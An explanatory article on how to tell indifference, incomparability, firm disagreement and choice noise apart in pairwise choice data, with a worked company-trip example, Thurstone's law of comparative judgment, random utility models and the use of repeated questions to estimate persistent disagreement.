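# Telling incomparability, indifference and disagreement apart in pairwise choice data

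## Three explanations of an even split

Pairwise choice data record which of two options people pick when they consider both together. The method has long been used in economics, political science, health care, marketing and transport research (Flanigan and Si, 2026, *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*), and developers of language models now rely on it too. An annotator reads two responses from a model and marks the better one, and the developer trains the model on many such marks. Analysts usually begin with the choice frequency, the share of choices between two options that went to a given one. A frequency near 50% is much harder to interpret than one near 100%, because several quite different populations can produce it.

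Suppose a company wants to reward its 1,000 employees with a weekend away and asks each of them to choose between the seaside (A) and the mountains (B). The form has two boxes, and an employee can submit it only after ticking exactly one. This is a forced choice: a question that accepts only "A" or "B" as an answer. Nobody signs the form, so the company holds anonymous data, choices recorded without any way to tell which of them came from the same person. The count comes out like this:

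| Option | Times chosen | Choice frequency |
|---|---|---|
| A: seaside | 500 | 50% |
| B: mountains | 500 | 50% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% |

### Indifferent, unable to compare, or firmly divided

Perhaps every employee is indifferent. Indifference means that a person ranks two options as exactly equal, so any improvement to one makes the person prefer it. These employees would tick a box at random. If the company added a free breakfast to the seaside trip, all 1,000 would choose the seaside.

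Or perhaps no employee can compare the trips. Incomparability means that a person ranks neither option above the other and does not rank them as equal. These employees want both rest at the seaside and adventure in the mountains, and have no settled idea of how much rest a day of adventure is worth. They too tick a box at random, because the form requires a choice. But a free breakfast at the seaside does not settle the matter for them, since they still don't know how to weigh rest against adventure. Researchers use this contrast in the small-improvement test, in which they make one option slightly better to see whether choices move towards it.

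The remaining possibility is a firm split, in which everyone has a strict and stable preference, some for A and the others for B. Here 500 employees would choose the sea whenever they were asked, and the other 500 would always choose the mountains. The even count describes only the company as a whole, since no employee is in doubt.

Logicians express these differences with a single relation, weak preference, written A ≽ B and read as "A is at least as good as B" in the eyes of one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its account of preference logic, derives the other relations from it:

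- The person strictly prefers A if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not.
- The person is indifferent if A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold.
- The options are incomparable for that person if neither holds.

Most applications of preference logic assume completeness, the condition that at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A always holds. This assumption rules out incomparability before the analyst looks at any data, so the analyst must attribute an even split to indifference or disagreement.

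Indifference and incomparability both leave a person without a strict preference. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, distinguish them by how the two options compare with others. A person is indifferent between two options only if every third option she strictly prefers to one is also strictly preferred to the other, and the same holds for every option she ranks below them. Suppose an employee scores a seaside trip 5 for rest and 1 for adventure, and a mountain trip 1 for rest and 5 for adventure. She ranks one trip above another only when it is at least as good on both counts and better on one. A mountain trip with a guide scores 1 for rest and 6 for adventure, so she ranks it above the plain mountain trip but still cannot rank it against the seaside. She is therefore not indifferent between the seaside and the plain mountain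 trip.

Flanigan and Si give a starker pair of cases, in which someone is asked how an automated rule should steer a runaway trolley. If the choice is between sparing an old sandwich and sparing a plastic bag, the person has no strong reason to pick either and is indifferent. If the choice is between sparing 1,000 people and sparing her own mother, two very important priorities pull in opposite directions, and she may be unable to reach a decision she would stand behind. Flanigan and Si call this second state conflict, which is one route to incomparability. A forced choice at best hides the conflict and at worst prompts an arbitrary answer, and the same two-box form would record both cases in the same way.

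Ties are not rare. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes a laboratory experiment with real incentives, designed to detect them. For one set of subjects, 83% of the preferences recovered from their choices contained at least one tie between different options, and the average number of ties was more than three.

Philosophers dispute whether two things can be incomparable in value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reviews the main objections. One is that one option is always better or the two are equal, but we don't know which. Another is that "better" is vague and has borderline cases, as "bald" does. An employee may fail to rank the two trips whichever account is right, and her failure to rank them is what affects the data. Some philosophers, including Ruth Chang, also distinguish incomparability from parity,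 a fourth relation in which two options are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. Tests on choice data treat incomparability and parity together.

### Choice noise

People also answer inconsistently because of choice noise, which is variation in one person's answers that comes from error or passing influences, not from a change in preference. An employee might misread the form, tick the wrong box, or favour a beach because she has just come in from the rain. Ok and Tserenjigmid give the example of a person who picks one option 99 times in 100. They find it more plausible that she strictly prefers that option, and that the one exception reflects a mistake or a change of mood, than that she is indifferent and breaks ties very unevenly.

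Noise can accompany any of the other explanations. If one in ten employees on each side of the firmly divided company ticks the wrong box, the seaside still gets 500 votes, 450 from employees who prefer it and 50 from those who prefer the mountains. Noise can also produce an even count almost by itself. Suppose all 1,000 employees mildly prefer the seaside but fill in the form so carelessly that each has only a 50.5% chance of ticking the box they meant to tick. The company should expect 505 votes for the seaside, and a result of 500 would not be surprising.

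Two quantities from *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) help distinguish these cases. A choice of the seaside is coded as +1 and a choice of the mountains as −1. Over many repeats of the same question, each employee has an average answer between −1 and +1. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of these averages across employees. In a firm split without noise, half the employees average +1 and half −1, so τ is 1. With the one-in-ten error rate, the averages shrink to +0.8 and −0.8, and τ falls to 0.64. If every employee answers at random, all the averages are 0 and so is τ.

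The other quantity is the non-strict share, α: the share of responses that express no strict preference, whether from indifference, incomparability or refusal. It concerns what people would express if the form let them. For the four pure cases the values are as follows, provided that people with no strict preference tick each box equally often:

| What lies behind the 500/500 count | τ | α |
|---|---|---|
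| Everyone is indifferent | 0 | 1 |
| Nobody can compare the options | 0 | 1 |
| Firm split, no noise | 1 | 0 |
| Noise alone | 0 | 0 |

The rows for indifference and incomparability are identical, so even an analyst who knew both quantities exactly would need another kind of evidence to tell these two states apart.

Many people who have no preference will tick whichever box comes first. If the company shuffles the order of the boxes from form to form, this habit also produces an even count, so the condition that they tick each box equally often is easier to meet than it seems.

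All four rows predict the 500/500 table equally well. Statisticians call two explanations observationally equivalent when they predict exactly the same data of a given kind, so that no amount of such data can distinguish them. Saravanan and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds for anonymous forced choices, so surveying 100,000 people in the same way would not help the company tell the explanations apart.

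### What the company should do

The company has to book something, and the best choice depends on why the staff are split. If the split is due to noise, averaging the answers works well, because errors in opposite directions cancel as answers accumulate, and a large enough count will reveal any slight preference the staff share. If each half firmly prefers a different destination, averaging does harm, because a single booking gives 500 people the trip they did not want. The company should then make two bookings, so that all 1,000 people get the trip they prefer.

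If employees find the trips incomparable, the company could ask further questions (would a shorter journey matter, are colleagues bringing their families?) or leave the choice open, so that employees can decide later or decline to decide. Indifferent employees won't mind if the company books the cheaper trip. But if the company mistakes incomparability for indifference and books the cheaper trip, it overrides people who may care a great deal about what each trip offers, as the person in the trolley case cares about her mother and about the 1,000.

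The opposite error can also do harm. A company that mistakes noise for a firm split will sort its staff into a seaside group and a mountain group based on one careless tick each, and many of them would have landed in the other group a week later. Saravanan and colleagues point out that stable differences between people need not be differences in what they value, so a high τ does not establish that the employees have different values. Half of them may have assumed that children could come along and the other half that they could not. Each group would then answer consistently and τ would be high, but a clearer question might make the disagreement disappear.

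### How groups came to stand in for individuals

The habit of reading group percentages as if they described one wavering mind goes back to the early theory of measurement in psychology. Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, set out in 1927 to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, began with one observer who compares the same two specimens many times. The observer's impression of each specimen fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and Thurstone defined his scale so that the impressions of any one specimen form a bell curve. Whichever specimen makes the stronger impression on a given occasion wins that comparison. The distance between two specimens on the scale then follows from how often each wins:

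S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the specimens' positions on the scale, σ₁ and σ₂ measure how widely impressions of each specimen fluctuate, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. x₁₂ is the share of comparisons that specimen 1 wins, converted into a distance on the bell curve. It is positive when the share is above 50%, negative when it is below, and zero at 50%, so an even split always puts the two specimens at the same point.

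In Case I of the law, one person makes all the judgments and may answer only "better" or "worse", never "equal". The equation gives a reasonable result here, since someone who favours each specimen half the time has shown no overall preference. But indifference and incomparability would still look the same.

Case II applies the same equation to a group in which each member judges each pair once. The variation now comes from differences between people instead of fluctuations in one person's judgment, so the bell curve, which was true by definition for a single observer, becomes an assumption about the group. Thurstone thought this assumption was probably safe for judgments of weight and less certain for handwriting. He accepted it on condition that the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features of a specimen. The firmly divided company breaks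 that condition. Case II would place the seaside and the mountains at the same point on the scale, and all 1,000 employees would disagree with that placement.

Thurstone, in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, applied the group version to moral opinion. He gave 266 students a list of 19 offences in all 171 possible pairs and asked them to underline the more serious offence in each. He told them to underline one even if the two seemed equally serious and they had to guess. He explained the theory using a single student who judges the whole list many times, but his data came from 266 students who each judged it once. He called this "a weak point in the argument".

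In one of his closer results, 56% of the students judged homicide more serious than rape. That percentage is consistent with the other 44% firmly holding the opposite view, but also with most of the students finding the two crimes equally grave, or impossible to rank, and guessing as instructed.

Thurstone checked his scale against the data. He calculated from the positions of seduction and forgery that 83% of students should judge seduction the worse offence, and 82% had. For some other pairs his calculation was off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and occasionally by 8 or 9. The agreement is some evidence against a student body divided into two opposed camps, since that would probably have made the percentages fit the bell curve less well. It is no evidence that individual students wavered, because the percentages would have been the same if each of the 266 had held a fixed opinion of every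 offence and those opinions had been spread along a bell curve. Thurstone had collected each student's complete set of answers, which could have shown whether the same students kept taking the same side, but he built the scale from the totals for each pair. No student had judged any pair twice.

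## State the rival explanations and see why the data cannot separate them

Thurstone could not tell from his totals whether his students wavered or disagreed with one another. A better calculation would not have helped, because exactly the same mathematical form can describe a person who cannot settle on a ranking and a group whose members have settled on different rankings.

### One person with many utility functions

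Economists usually describe a preference with a utility function, which gives every option a number, with higher numbers for better options. A single utility function cannot describe someone who finds two options incomparable, because one option's number is always higher than, lower than or equal to the other's. A person with one function therefore prefers the seaside, prefers the mountains or finds them equally good.

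The usual remedy is to give the person a whole set of functions, U. She finds x at least as good as y when every function in the set agrees:

x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U

She is indifferent between x and y if every function gives them the same number. The options are incomparable for her if one function puts x higher and another puts y higher. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) developed this idea for lotteries, which are options that pay various prizes with known probabilities. They showed that a set of utility functions represents any preference over lotteries, complete or not, that satisfies the other standard axioms of expected utility theory, provided the range of prizes meets a technical condition. They also showed that this set is unique in a well-defined sense.

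The employee who scores trips for rest and adventure is an example. She gives the seaside 5 for rest and 1 for adventure, the mountains 1 and 5, and the mountains with a guide 1 and 6. Let w be the weight she puts on rest, so that adventure gets 1 − w. Each value of w turns her scores into a utility function:

- Seaside: 5w + (1 − w) = 1 + 4w
- Mountains: w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 4w
- Mountains with a guide: w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 5w

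Suppose she regards every weight w strictly between 0 and 1 as reasonable. All her functions then rank the guided mountain trip above the plain one, but they rank the seaside above the plain trip only when w is above 1/2. The guided trip ranks above the seaside at some weights and below it at others, so the set of functions reproduces her earlier ranking.

The same functions could instead belong to different people. Each employee then has one weight and therefore a complete ranking, and the company calls one trip better for the staff only if every employee prefers it. This unanimity ranking has the same form as the undecided employee's own preference. It places the guided trip above the plain one and leaves the seaside unranked. Someone who saw only the ranking could not tell whether it came from one employee with no settled weight or from a staff whose settled weights differ. The uniqueness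 result doesn't help, because it recovers the functions but not who holds them.

### The same frequencies on every menu

A set of functions contains no probabilities, so it can't predict choice frequencies without an added assumption about how the undecided employee picks. Suppose she draws a new weight for each choice, with all weights equally likely, and takes the trip that scores highest at that weight. We can compare her with a staff of 1,000 people, each with a fixed weight, whose weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

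She picks the seaside over the mountains half the time, because half of the weights are above 1/2. For the same reason, 500 of the 1,000 employees pick the seaside. If the mountain trip comes with a guide, the seaside wins only when 1 + 4w is greater than 6 − 5w, which means w must be above 5/9. She then picks the seaside 44% of the time, and about 444 employees pick it.

The company might hope to learn more from a longer menu. It could add a trip to a lake that scores 4 for rest and 4 for adventure, and therefore 4 at every weight. On a menu of seaside, mountains and lake, the seaside wins when the weight is above 3/4, the mountains win when it is below 1/4, and the lake wins in between. The expected frequencies are 25%, 25% and 50%, for the one employee and for the staff alike. The same reasoning covers menus of any length:

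frequency of x on a menu = share of the weights at which x scores highest on that menu

This share is the same number whether it is the probability that one undecided employee makes a choice or the proportion of staff who make it. Economists call this kind of model random utility (Strzalecki, 2025, *Random Utility*). They use the same mathematics for one person who randomises and for a population of people with stable but different preferences.

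Choices from longer menus could still refute both explanations, but that would not help the company choose between them. If the seaside's share rose when the company added the lake, no distribution of weights could explain the rise, because adding an option cannot move an existing one into first place.

The company can tell the explanations apart only if it can link two answers from the same person. If it asks the undecided employee twice about the seaside and the mountains, half the time her two draws fall on opposite sides of 1/2 and she contradicts herself, while an employee with a fixed weight never does. The company can't see this difference on anonymous forms because it doesn't know which answers came from the same person.

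Someone who can't compare the trips might fill in the form by drawing a fresh weight, but she might also toss a coin or tick whatever her neighbour ticked. The representation by Dubra and colleagues describes when she has no ranking, but not what she does then. A general account of what we can infer from a count should therefore not depend on any particular set of weights.

### Three quantities behind one count

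Saravanan and colleagues offer such an account. They do without utility functions and describe people only by their responses to a given question. Each person has a type, z, which covers everything lasting about her that affects her answer, including her values, her tastes and the way she reads the question. When she considers the question, she arrives at one of three responses in her own mind: +1 if she prefers the seaside, −1 if she prefers the mountains, and 0 if she has no strict preference. Two numbers describe how a person of type z responds:

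- a(z) is the probability that she arrives at 0.
- m(z) is her average response, which equals the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1.

Imagine an employee who, depending on the day, prefers the seaside with probability 0.4, prefers the mountains with probability 0.1, and otherwise has no preference. For her, a(z) is 0.5 and m(z) is 0.3. Her average could not have been larger than 0.5 however strongly she favoured the seaside on her decided days, because half of her responses are zeros. The same limit applies to everyone:

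|m(z)| ≤ 1 − a(z)

Three quantities describe the whole company. The population mean of m(z) is μ, the lead of the seaside over the mountains. The population variance of m(z) is τ, the persistent disagreement, and the population mean of a(z) is α, the non-strict share.

The form has no box for 0, so the model needs a rule for people who arrive there. Saravanan and colleagues have them toss a fair coin. The coin gives each trip the same number of extra ticks on average, so it does not change the lead, and the expected share of ticks for the seaside is

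P(A) = (1 + μ) / 2

Neither τ nor α appears in this formula. From an anonymous survey of unlimited size, the company could learn μ exactly, but nothing else about the staff except what follows from μ.

### How much the count leaves open

Something does follow from μ. A company in which 99% choose the seaside cannot consist mainly of people who tossed coins. Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly which combinations of τ and α are possible for a given μ. Neither quantity can be negative, and they must satisfy

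α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The limit on α holds because the lead of the whole company cannot exceed the average size of the individual leads, and because nobody's lead can exceed the share of her responses that are strict:

|μ| ≤ average of |m(z)| ≤ average of (1 − a(z)) = 1 − α

Put less formally, a lead of 40 percentage points requires at least 40% of the responses to be strict.

Since τ is a variance, it equals the average of m(z)² minus μ². Because m(z) lies between −1 and +1, m(z)² is at most |m(z)|, which is at most 1 − a(z). The average of m(z)² is therefore at most 1 − α, and subtracting μ² gives the limit τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

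These inequalities would be less useful if some of the combinations they allow could never occur, but all of them can. Choose any permitted μ and α, and imagine a company whose employees are all alike, each with an average response of μ and a probability α of having no strict preference. Nobody differs from anybody else, so τ is 0. Next, imagine a company with the same μ and α that consists of three groups:

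- A share (1 − α + μ)/2 always prefers the seaside.
- A share (1 − α − μ)/2 always prefers the mountains.
- A share α never has a strict preference.

In this company the average of m(z)² is 1 − α, so τ reaches its limit of 1 − α − μ². If a fraction λ of the staff comes from the company with three groups and the rest from the company of identical employees, the mixture has the same μ and α, and its τ is λ times the limit. Varying λ from 0 to 1 therefore gives every permitted value of τ.

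For an even split, μ is 0 and the limits become α ≤ 1 and τ ≤ 1 − α. The possible combinations of τ and α fill a triangle. Its corners, written as (τ, α), are the pure cases from the earlier table: noise at (0, 0), a firm split at (1, 0) and no strict preferences at (0, 1). Most real companies would fall between the corners. A company with 250 firm supporters of each trip and 500 employees with no preference lies at (0.5, 0.5), halfway along an edge.

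An uneven count leaves a good deal open as well. Suppose 700 employees tick the seaside and 300 the mountains, so that μ is 0.4. Then α can be anything up to 0.6, and τ can be anything up to 0.84 − α. Four very different companies mark the corners of this region:

| The staff | τ | α |
|---|---|---|
| Each employee prefers the seaside on 70% of occasions and the mountains on 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 700 always prefer the seaside and 300 always prefer the mountains | 0.84 | 0 |
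| 400 always prefer the seaside and 600 have no strict preference | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| Each employee prefers the seaside on 40% of occasions and otherwise has no strict preference | 0 | 0.6 |

We would expect the same 700 to 300 split in all four companies. In the company with 700 firm supporters of the seaside, booking the beach would give 300 people a trip they did not want. In the company with 400 supporters, nobody prefers the mountains, and the 300 ticks for the mountains come from coin tosses. A manager who tries to accommodate a 30% minority may therefore be wrong that such a minority exists.

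The region is largest when the choices split evenly and shrinks as they become more one-sided. If 95% choose the seaside, μ is 0.9, so α is at most 0.1 and τ at most 0.19.

Asking about many pairs of trips instead of one would not let the company separate the explanations. Saravanan and colleagues prove that whichever permitted combination of τ and α is chosen for each question, a single population can fit them all. Their proof relies on the model placing no restriction on how a person's answers to different questions are related. An analyst who assumed that everybody weighs rest against adventure could exclude some of these populations, but the employee who draws a new weight each time and the staff with fixed weights would both remain possible.

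### Why no test beats chance

Suppose an analyst designs a test that takes n anonymous forms and returns either "firm split" or "no strict preferences". The ticks follow the same probability distribution in both kinds of company, so the test returns "firm split" with the same probability, p, in each. It is therefore wrong with probability p in a company without strict preferences and with probability 1 − p in a firmly divided one. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

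This argument holds for any number of forms and any test. A test that always returns "firm split" is right in a divided company but always wrong in the other. A coin toss is wrong half the time in both, and no test has a lower worst-case error rate. Saravanan and colleagues extend the argument to decisions, showing that if the right action in one company is wrong in the other, any rule that uses only the anonymous answers will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them.

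The analyst may have other reasons to expect a split. If the staff have argued about the sea and the mountains for years, she might consider a firm split three times as likely as a lack of preferences. She should still consider it three times as likely after the count, because the count was equally probable either way. Similarly, if she estimates a definite amount of disagreement by fitting a statistical model to anonymous forced choices, that figure must come partly from the model's assumptions.

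Experimental economists face a related difficulty with lotteries. They often find that more people choose the safer of two lotteries than put a higher value on it, and some conclude that people have no stable preferences. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show that stable preferences can produce this gap. Their weakest assumptions require only that each person favours the same lottery more often than not, both when choosing and when valuing.

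Suppose, for example, that 60% of people prefer the safer of two lotteries and 40% prefer the riskier one. Those who prefer the safer lottery choose it 55% of the time and value it more highly 95% of the time. Those who prefer the riskier lottery mistakenly choose the safer one 5% of the time and mistakenly value it more highly 45% of the time. Overall, 35% of choices and 75% of valuations favour the safer lottery, although nobody's preference changes between the tasks. The gap arises because people who prefer the safer lottery make most of the errors in choice, while the others make most of the errors in valuation.

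O'Donoghue and colleagues then reanalyzed 323 experiments from the earlier literature. Under their strictest assumptions about noise and differences between people, 45% of the experiments fell outside the range that stable preferences allow, but only 20% did so by a statistically detectable margin. In another 424 experiments, the same subjects had both made choices and given valuations. The group shares again gave little reason to reject stable preferences, with 12% of these experiments detectably outside the range. But when O'Donoghue and colleagues linked each subject's choices to their valuations, and assumed that preferences and noise both follow normal distributions, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groupings of the data. They acknowledge that a rejection could reflect a false assumption about noise or differences between people, but the comparison still shows how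 much information the group shares had left out.

### When undecided people lean to one side

The fair coin flatters anonymous data. Saravanan and colleagues chose it to give forced choices their best chance, and they note that an unfair or unknown rule would make matters worse. Let c be the average tick of people who have no strict preference, coded like the other answers. If they always tick the seaside, c is +1. If they always tick the mountains, c is −1, and with a fair coin it is 0. The average of all the recorded ticks is then

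observed mean = μ + cα

The company sees only the total count for each trip. Suppose 200 employees prefer the seaside, 200 prefer the mountains, and the remaining 600 have no preference but each tick the seaside with probability 5/6. The expected count for the seaside is 200 + 500 = 700. This gives the same 700 to 300 split as before, even though the employees who have a preference are evenly divided.

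A lean can also hide one option's lead. If 500 employees prefer the seaside and the other 500 have no preference but tick the mountains because the company went there last year, the count is 500 to 500, even though everyone with a preference prefers the seaside. If the company doesn't know c, an even count is compatible with any μ between −0.5 and +0.5, so the company can't tell even the average direction of its employees' preferences.

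Shuffling the boxes removes a lean towards the first box, but not a lean towards last year's destination or the cheaper trip, because these follow the option wherever it appears on the form. Annotators who judge AI responses might lean in a similar way, such as by picking the longer response whenever they cannot decide.

Saravanan and colleagues presented their work as a workshop paper at a machine-learning conference in 2026 and validated it only on synthetic data. Readers can check the inequalities by hand, since the proofs are short, but synthetic data cannot show which part of the region real populations occupy. Saravanan and colleagues simulated three kinds of question, with (τ, α) set to (0.02, 0.02), (0.35, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.35), and used the same values of μ for each kind. The best responses were, respectively, to average out the noise, to cater for different tastes, and to ask further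 questions or abstain. A rule given only 512 anonymous answers per question chose among these responses about as well as chance. A rule also given repeats, which reveal τ, and answers with an option to abstain, which reveal α, reliably chose the right one. Because the data were generated from the constructions in the paper's own proofs, the simulation checks the mathematics but cannot show that people behave as the model assumes.

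### What a split would show about the options

An analyst may want to draw a conclusion about the trips themselves as well as about the staff. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, provides one way to connect the two. He builds on a proposal by another philosopher, Joshua Gert, that a comparison of value is a claim about which preferences are rational. By a preference he means a disposition to make a reasoned choice of one option over the other. Someone who is indifferent is equally ready to choose either. Someone with no such disposition feels a conflict between the reasons on each side, and if she has to choose, she does so without resolving it. Each relation between two options then corresponds to a rule about attitudes:

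| Relation between A and B | Attitudes that are rationally permissible |
|---|---|
| A is better | Only a preference for A |
| A and B are equally good | Only indifference |
| A and B are on a par | A preference for A and a preference for B, perhaps among others |
| A and B are incomparable | Neither a preference nor indifference |

Rabinowicz borrows an example of parity from Ruth Chang, who compares Mozart and Michelangelo as artists. On his analysis, a person can prefer either one without making a mistake. He argues that incomparability is easy to find between things of different kinds, such as a person and a state of affairs, since it seems to make no sense to prefer either one or to be indifferent between them. He doubts only whether it occurs between things that can be judged in the same respect. One of his most promising candidates is the case of a parent who must choose which of her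 children to save, but he wonders whether the objection to preferring one child is rational or moral.

His formal model again takes the form of a unanimity ranking, in which one option is better than another when every permissible preference ordering places it higher. Gert instead gave each item its own range of permissible preference strengths, and called one item better only if the bottom of its range lay above the top of the other's. Suppose the range for the seaside trip is 10 to 40, and adding a free breakfast raises it to 11 to 41. The ranges overlap, so Gert's rule does not count the trip with breakfast as better than the trip alone. The rule fails because separate ranges do not record that each person who values the trip values it more with breakfast. Anonymous answers similarly lose the links between a person's attitudes.

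The firmly divided company has 500 employees on each side and a τ of 1. If all of these preferences are rationally permissible, then on Rabinowicz's view the trips are on a par. This is surprising because every employee ranks the trips without difficulty, whereas philosophers often introduce parity through a person who cannot rank two options. A firm split and parity are therefore compatible explanations, as the first is about the employees and the second is about the trips.

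The company could not reach that conclusion from its choice data alone, because a record of opposing preferences does not show that both are permissible. Rabinowicz assumes that people know the options they are comparing, but half the staff may have chosen the seaside without knowing that the beach was closed. He also assumes that everyone compares the options in the same respect. If half the staff chose the seaside as better for rest and the other half chose the mountains as better for adventure, both may be right, and they may not disagree.

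Unanimity would not rule out parity either. A company that happened to employ 1,000 beach lovers would vote 1,000 to 0 for the seaside even if the trips were on a par, since each employee would have one of the permissible preferences. If the employees had no strict preferences, being indifferent would fit equally good trips, and feeling torn would fit incomparable ones. But feeling torn may be permissible without being required. Rabinowicz calls options "weakly incomparable" when a person is permitted to have neither a preference nor indifference between them, and options on a par can be weakly incomparable too. The company could therefore know μ, τ and α exactly and still not know how the trips compare in value.

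Rabinowicz's account is open to dispute. In *Value relations revisited*, Rabinowicz (2012) conceded that the earlier model was vulnerable to several objections and proposed to meet them by no longer treating a preference as an attitude towards a pair of items. Chang, who introduced the notion of parity, does not accept that value comparisons are claims about rational preferences. Anyone who agrees with her would need a separate argument to infer parity between the trips from a split among the employees, even if the employees are all rational and well informed.

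## Ask the same person the same question again

To learn τ, the company has to match two answers from the same employee. A code number is enough for this, so the company doesn't need to learn anyone's name. Employees keep the number from their first form and write it on a second form a few weeks later.

### Planning the repeats

Asking the same person the same question again is most useful where the first count was close to even, because such counts are compatible with the widest range of τ. It also helps to repeat a few questions on which nearly everyone agrees, since changed answers to those give a rough measure of carelessness.

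In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed participants pairs of fictional patients and asked which of the two should receive the only available kidney. Each participant took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. Three of these were meant to be easy and three were meant to divide people. In the larger of their two studies, participants made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time for the easy pairs, but only about 87% of the time for the divisive ones. Misplaced clicks should be about as common for both kinds of pair, so they can explain little of the inconsistency on the divisive ones.

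The company should put other questions between the repeated ones, so employees consider the trips afresh. Boerstler and colleagues used 60 pairs of patients in each session, most generated at random. They also varied which patient appeared on the left and the order of the patients' features.

It is better to draw the order of the boxes at random for each employee on each form. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 employees have no preference and always tick the left-hand box. If the seaside is on the left both times, all 200 give the same answer twice and look like firm supporters of the seaside. If the company reverses the boxes for everyone on the second form, all 200 change their answer. With random orders, about half of the 200 see the boxes reversed, so about 100 change their answer, as many as if they had all tossed coins. The company can also compare employees who saw the boxes reversed with those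 who saw the same order twice. If answers change more often after a reversal, some people are choosing by position.

The interval between the forms determines what counts as persistent. If employees fill in both forms on the same rainy afternoon, a passing wish for sunshine can affect both answers and look like a lasting preference, and employees may remember what they ticked. After a year, some employees will have had children or hurt a knee, and a changed answer may reflect a changed preference. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) reviews how language technology researchers chose their intervals and finds two teams that compared several. One team waited a week, two weeks or a month, and the other between a few minutes and a few days. In both cases, people became less consistent as the interval grew. The paper's own experiment used two weeks. An analyst should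 therefore state the interval whenever she reports τ.

### From two answers to τ

Let Y₁ and Y₂ be an employee's two answers, coded +1 for the seaside and −1 for the mountains. As before, m(z) is the average answer of a person of type z. The calculation assumes that the employee's average is the same on both occasions and that her two answers are independent given her type. A firm supporter of the seaside meets both conditions, and so does someone who tosses a new coin each time.

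The product Y₁Y₂ is +1 if she repeats her answer and −1 if she changes it. Since the two answers are independent given her type, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

average of Y₁Y₂ for type z = m(z) × m(z) = m(z)²

For the staff as a whole, the average of Y₁Y₂ is therefore the average of m(z)². Each answer taken alone has the average μ. The covariance of two quantities, which measures how far they vary together, is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Saravanan and colleagues use this to show that

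Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = average of m(z)² − μ² = τ

The last step is the definition of a variance.

The same result is easier to use when it is written in terms of disagreement. Let D_diff be the probability that two different employees, picked at random, give different answers, and let D_same be the probability that one employee's two answers differ. The product of two answers is −1 when they differ and +1 otherwise, so its average is 1 − 2D_same for one employee asked twice. For two different employees, whose answers are unrelated, the average is μ², so 1 − 2D_diff = μ². Putting these together gives

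D_diff − D_same = τ/2

The company can calculate D_diff from the ordinary count, since it equals (1 − μ²)/2. It needs repeats only for D_same.

With a 500 to 500 count, μ is 0 and two randomly chosen employees disagree 50% of the time. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 employees change their answer on the second form, so people disagree with themselves 20% of the time. The gap between the two rates is 30 percentage points, and τ is twice that, or 0.6. Nobody would have changed their answer if the firm were split without noise, and about 500 people would have if everyone had answered at random.

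An uneven count works in the same way. The four companies described earlier, each with 700 ticks for the seaside and 300 for the mountains, all have a D_diff of 42%. Their second forms would differ:

| The staff | Expected number who change their answer | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Each employee prefers the seaside on 70% of occasions and the mountains on 30% | 420 | 0 |
| 700 always prefer the seaside and 300 always prefer the mountains | 0 | 0.84 |
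| 400 always prefer the seaside and 600 have no strict preference | 300 | 0.24 |
| Each employee prefers the seaside on 40% of occasions and otherwise has no strict preference | 420 | 0 |

If 300 people change their answer, the manager can no longer suppose that the 300 ticks for the mountains came from a minority who firmly prefer them. But we would expect 420 changes whether employees always have a strict preference on the day or usually have none.

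The assumption that people's averages stay the same can fail even without an outside event. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, asked 308 people in the UK and Germany to choose from 15 menus of lotteries, showing each menu five times and giving no feedback. The share of people whose choices fitted a single strict ranking nearly doubled between the beginning and the end, reaching 57.5%. Some participants seem to have worked out what they wanted while answering. When this happens, the covariance between an early and a late answer captures only the differences between people that are common to both occasions, and need not equal τ on either. A few practice questions before the first form should reduce the problem.

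### What two answers leave open

A τ of 0.6 with an even count does not reveal how the disagreement is spread over the staff. Consider two companies:

- In the first, 300 employees always choose the seaside, 300 always choose the mountains, and 400 toss a coin each time.
- In the second, every employee has a favourite and chooses it about 89% of the time. The seaside is the favourite of 500 employees and the mountains of the other 500.

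In the first company, m(z)² is 1 for 60% of the staff and 0 for the rest, which averages 0.6. In the second, m(z) is about +0.775 or −0.775, so m(z)² is 0.6 for everyone. Both companies therefore have a τ of 0.6, and we would expect 200 people in each to change their answer. The company could not say how many of its employees never waver, because the share could be anything from 0 to 60%.

The difference matters for the booking because two bookings would give every employee in the second company her favourite, while 400 people in the first company have no favourite.

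A third answer does not help here. In either company we would expect 700 people to give the same answer three times. But with a fourth answer the two companies come apart:

| Four answers from each employee | 600 firm, 400 tossing coins | Everyone chooses a favourite 89% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 650 | 620 |
| Three of one and one of the other | 200 | 320 |
| Two of each | 150 | 60 |

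By the same reasoning, the average of the product Y₁Y₂Y₃Y₄ equals the average of m(z)⁴. The product is −1 when the answers split three to one and +1 otherwise, so its average is 0.6 in the first company and 0.36 in the second.

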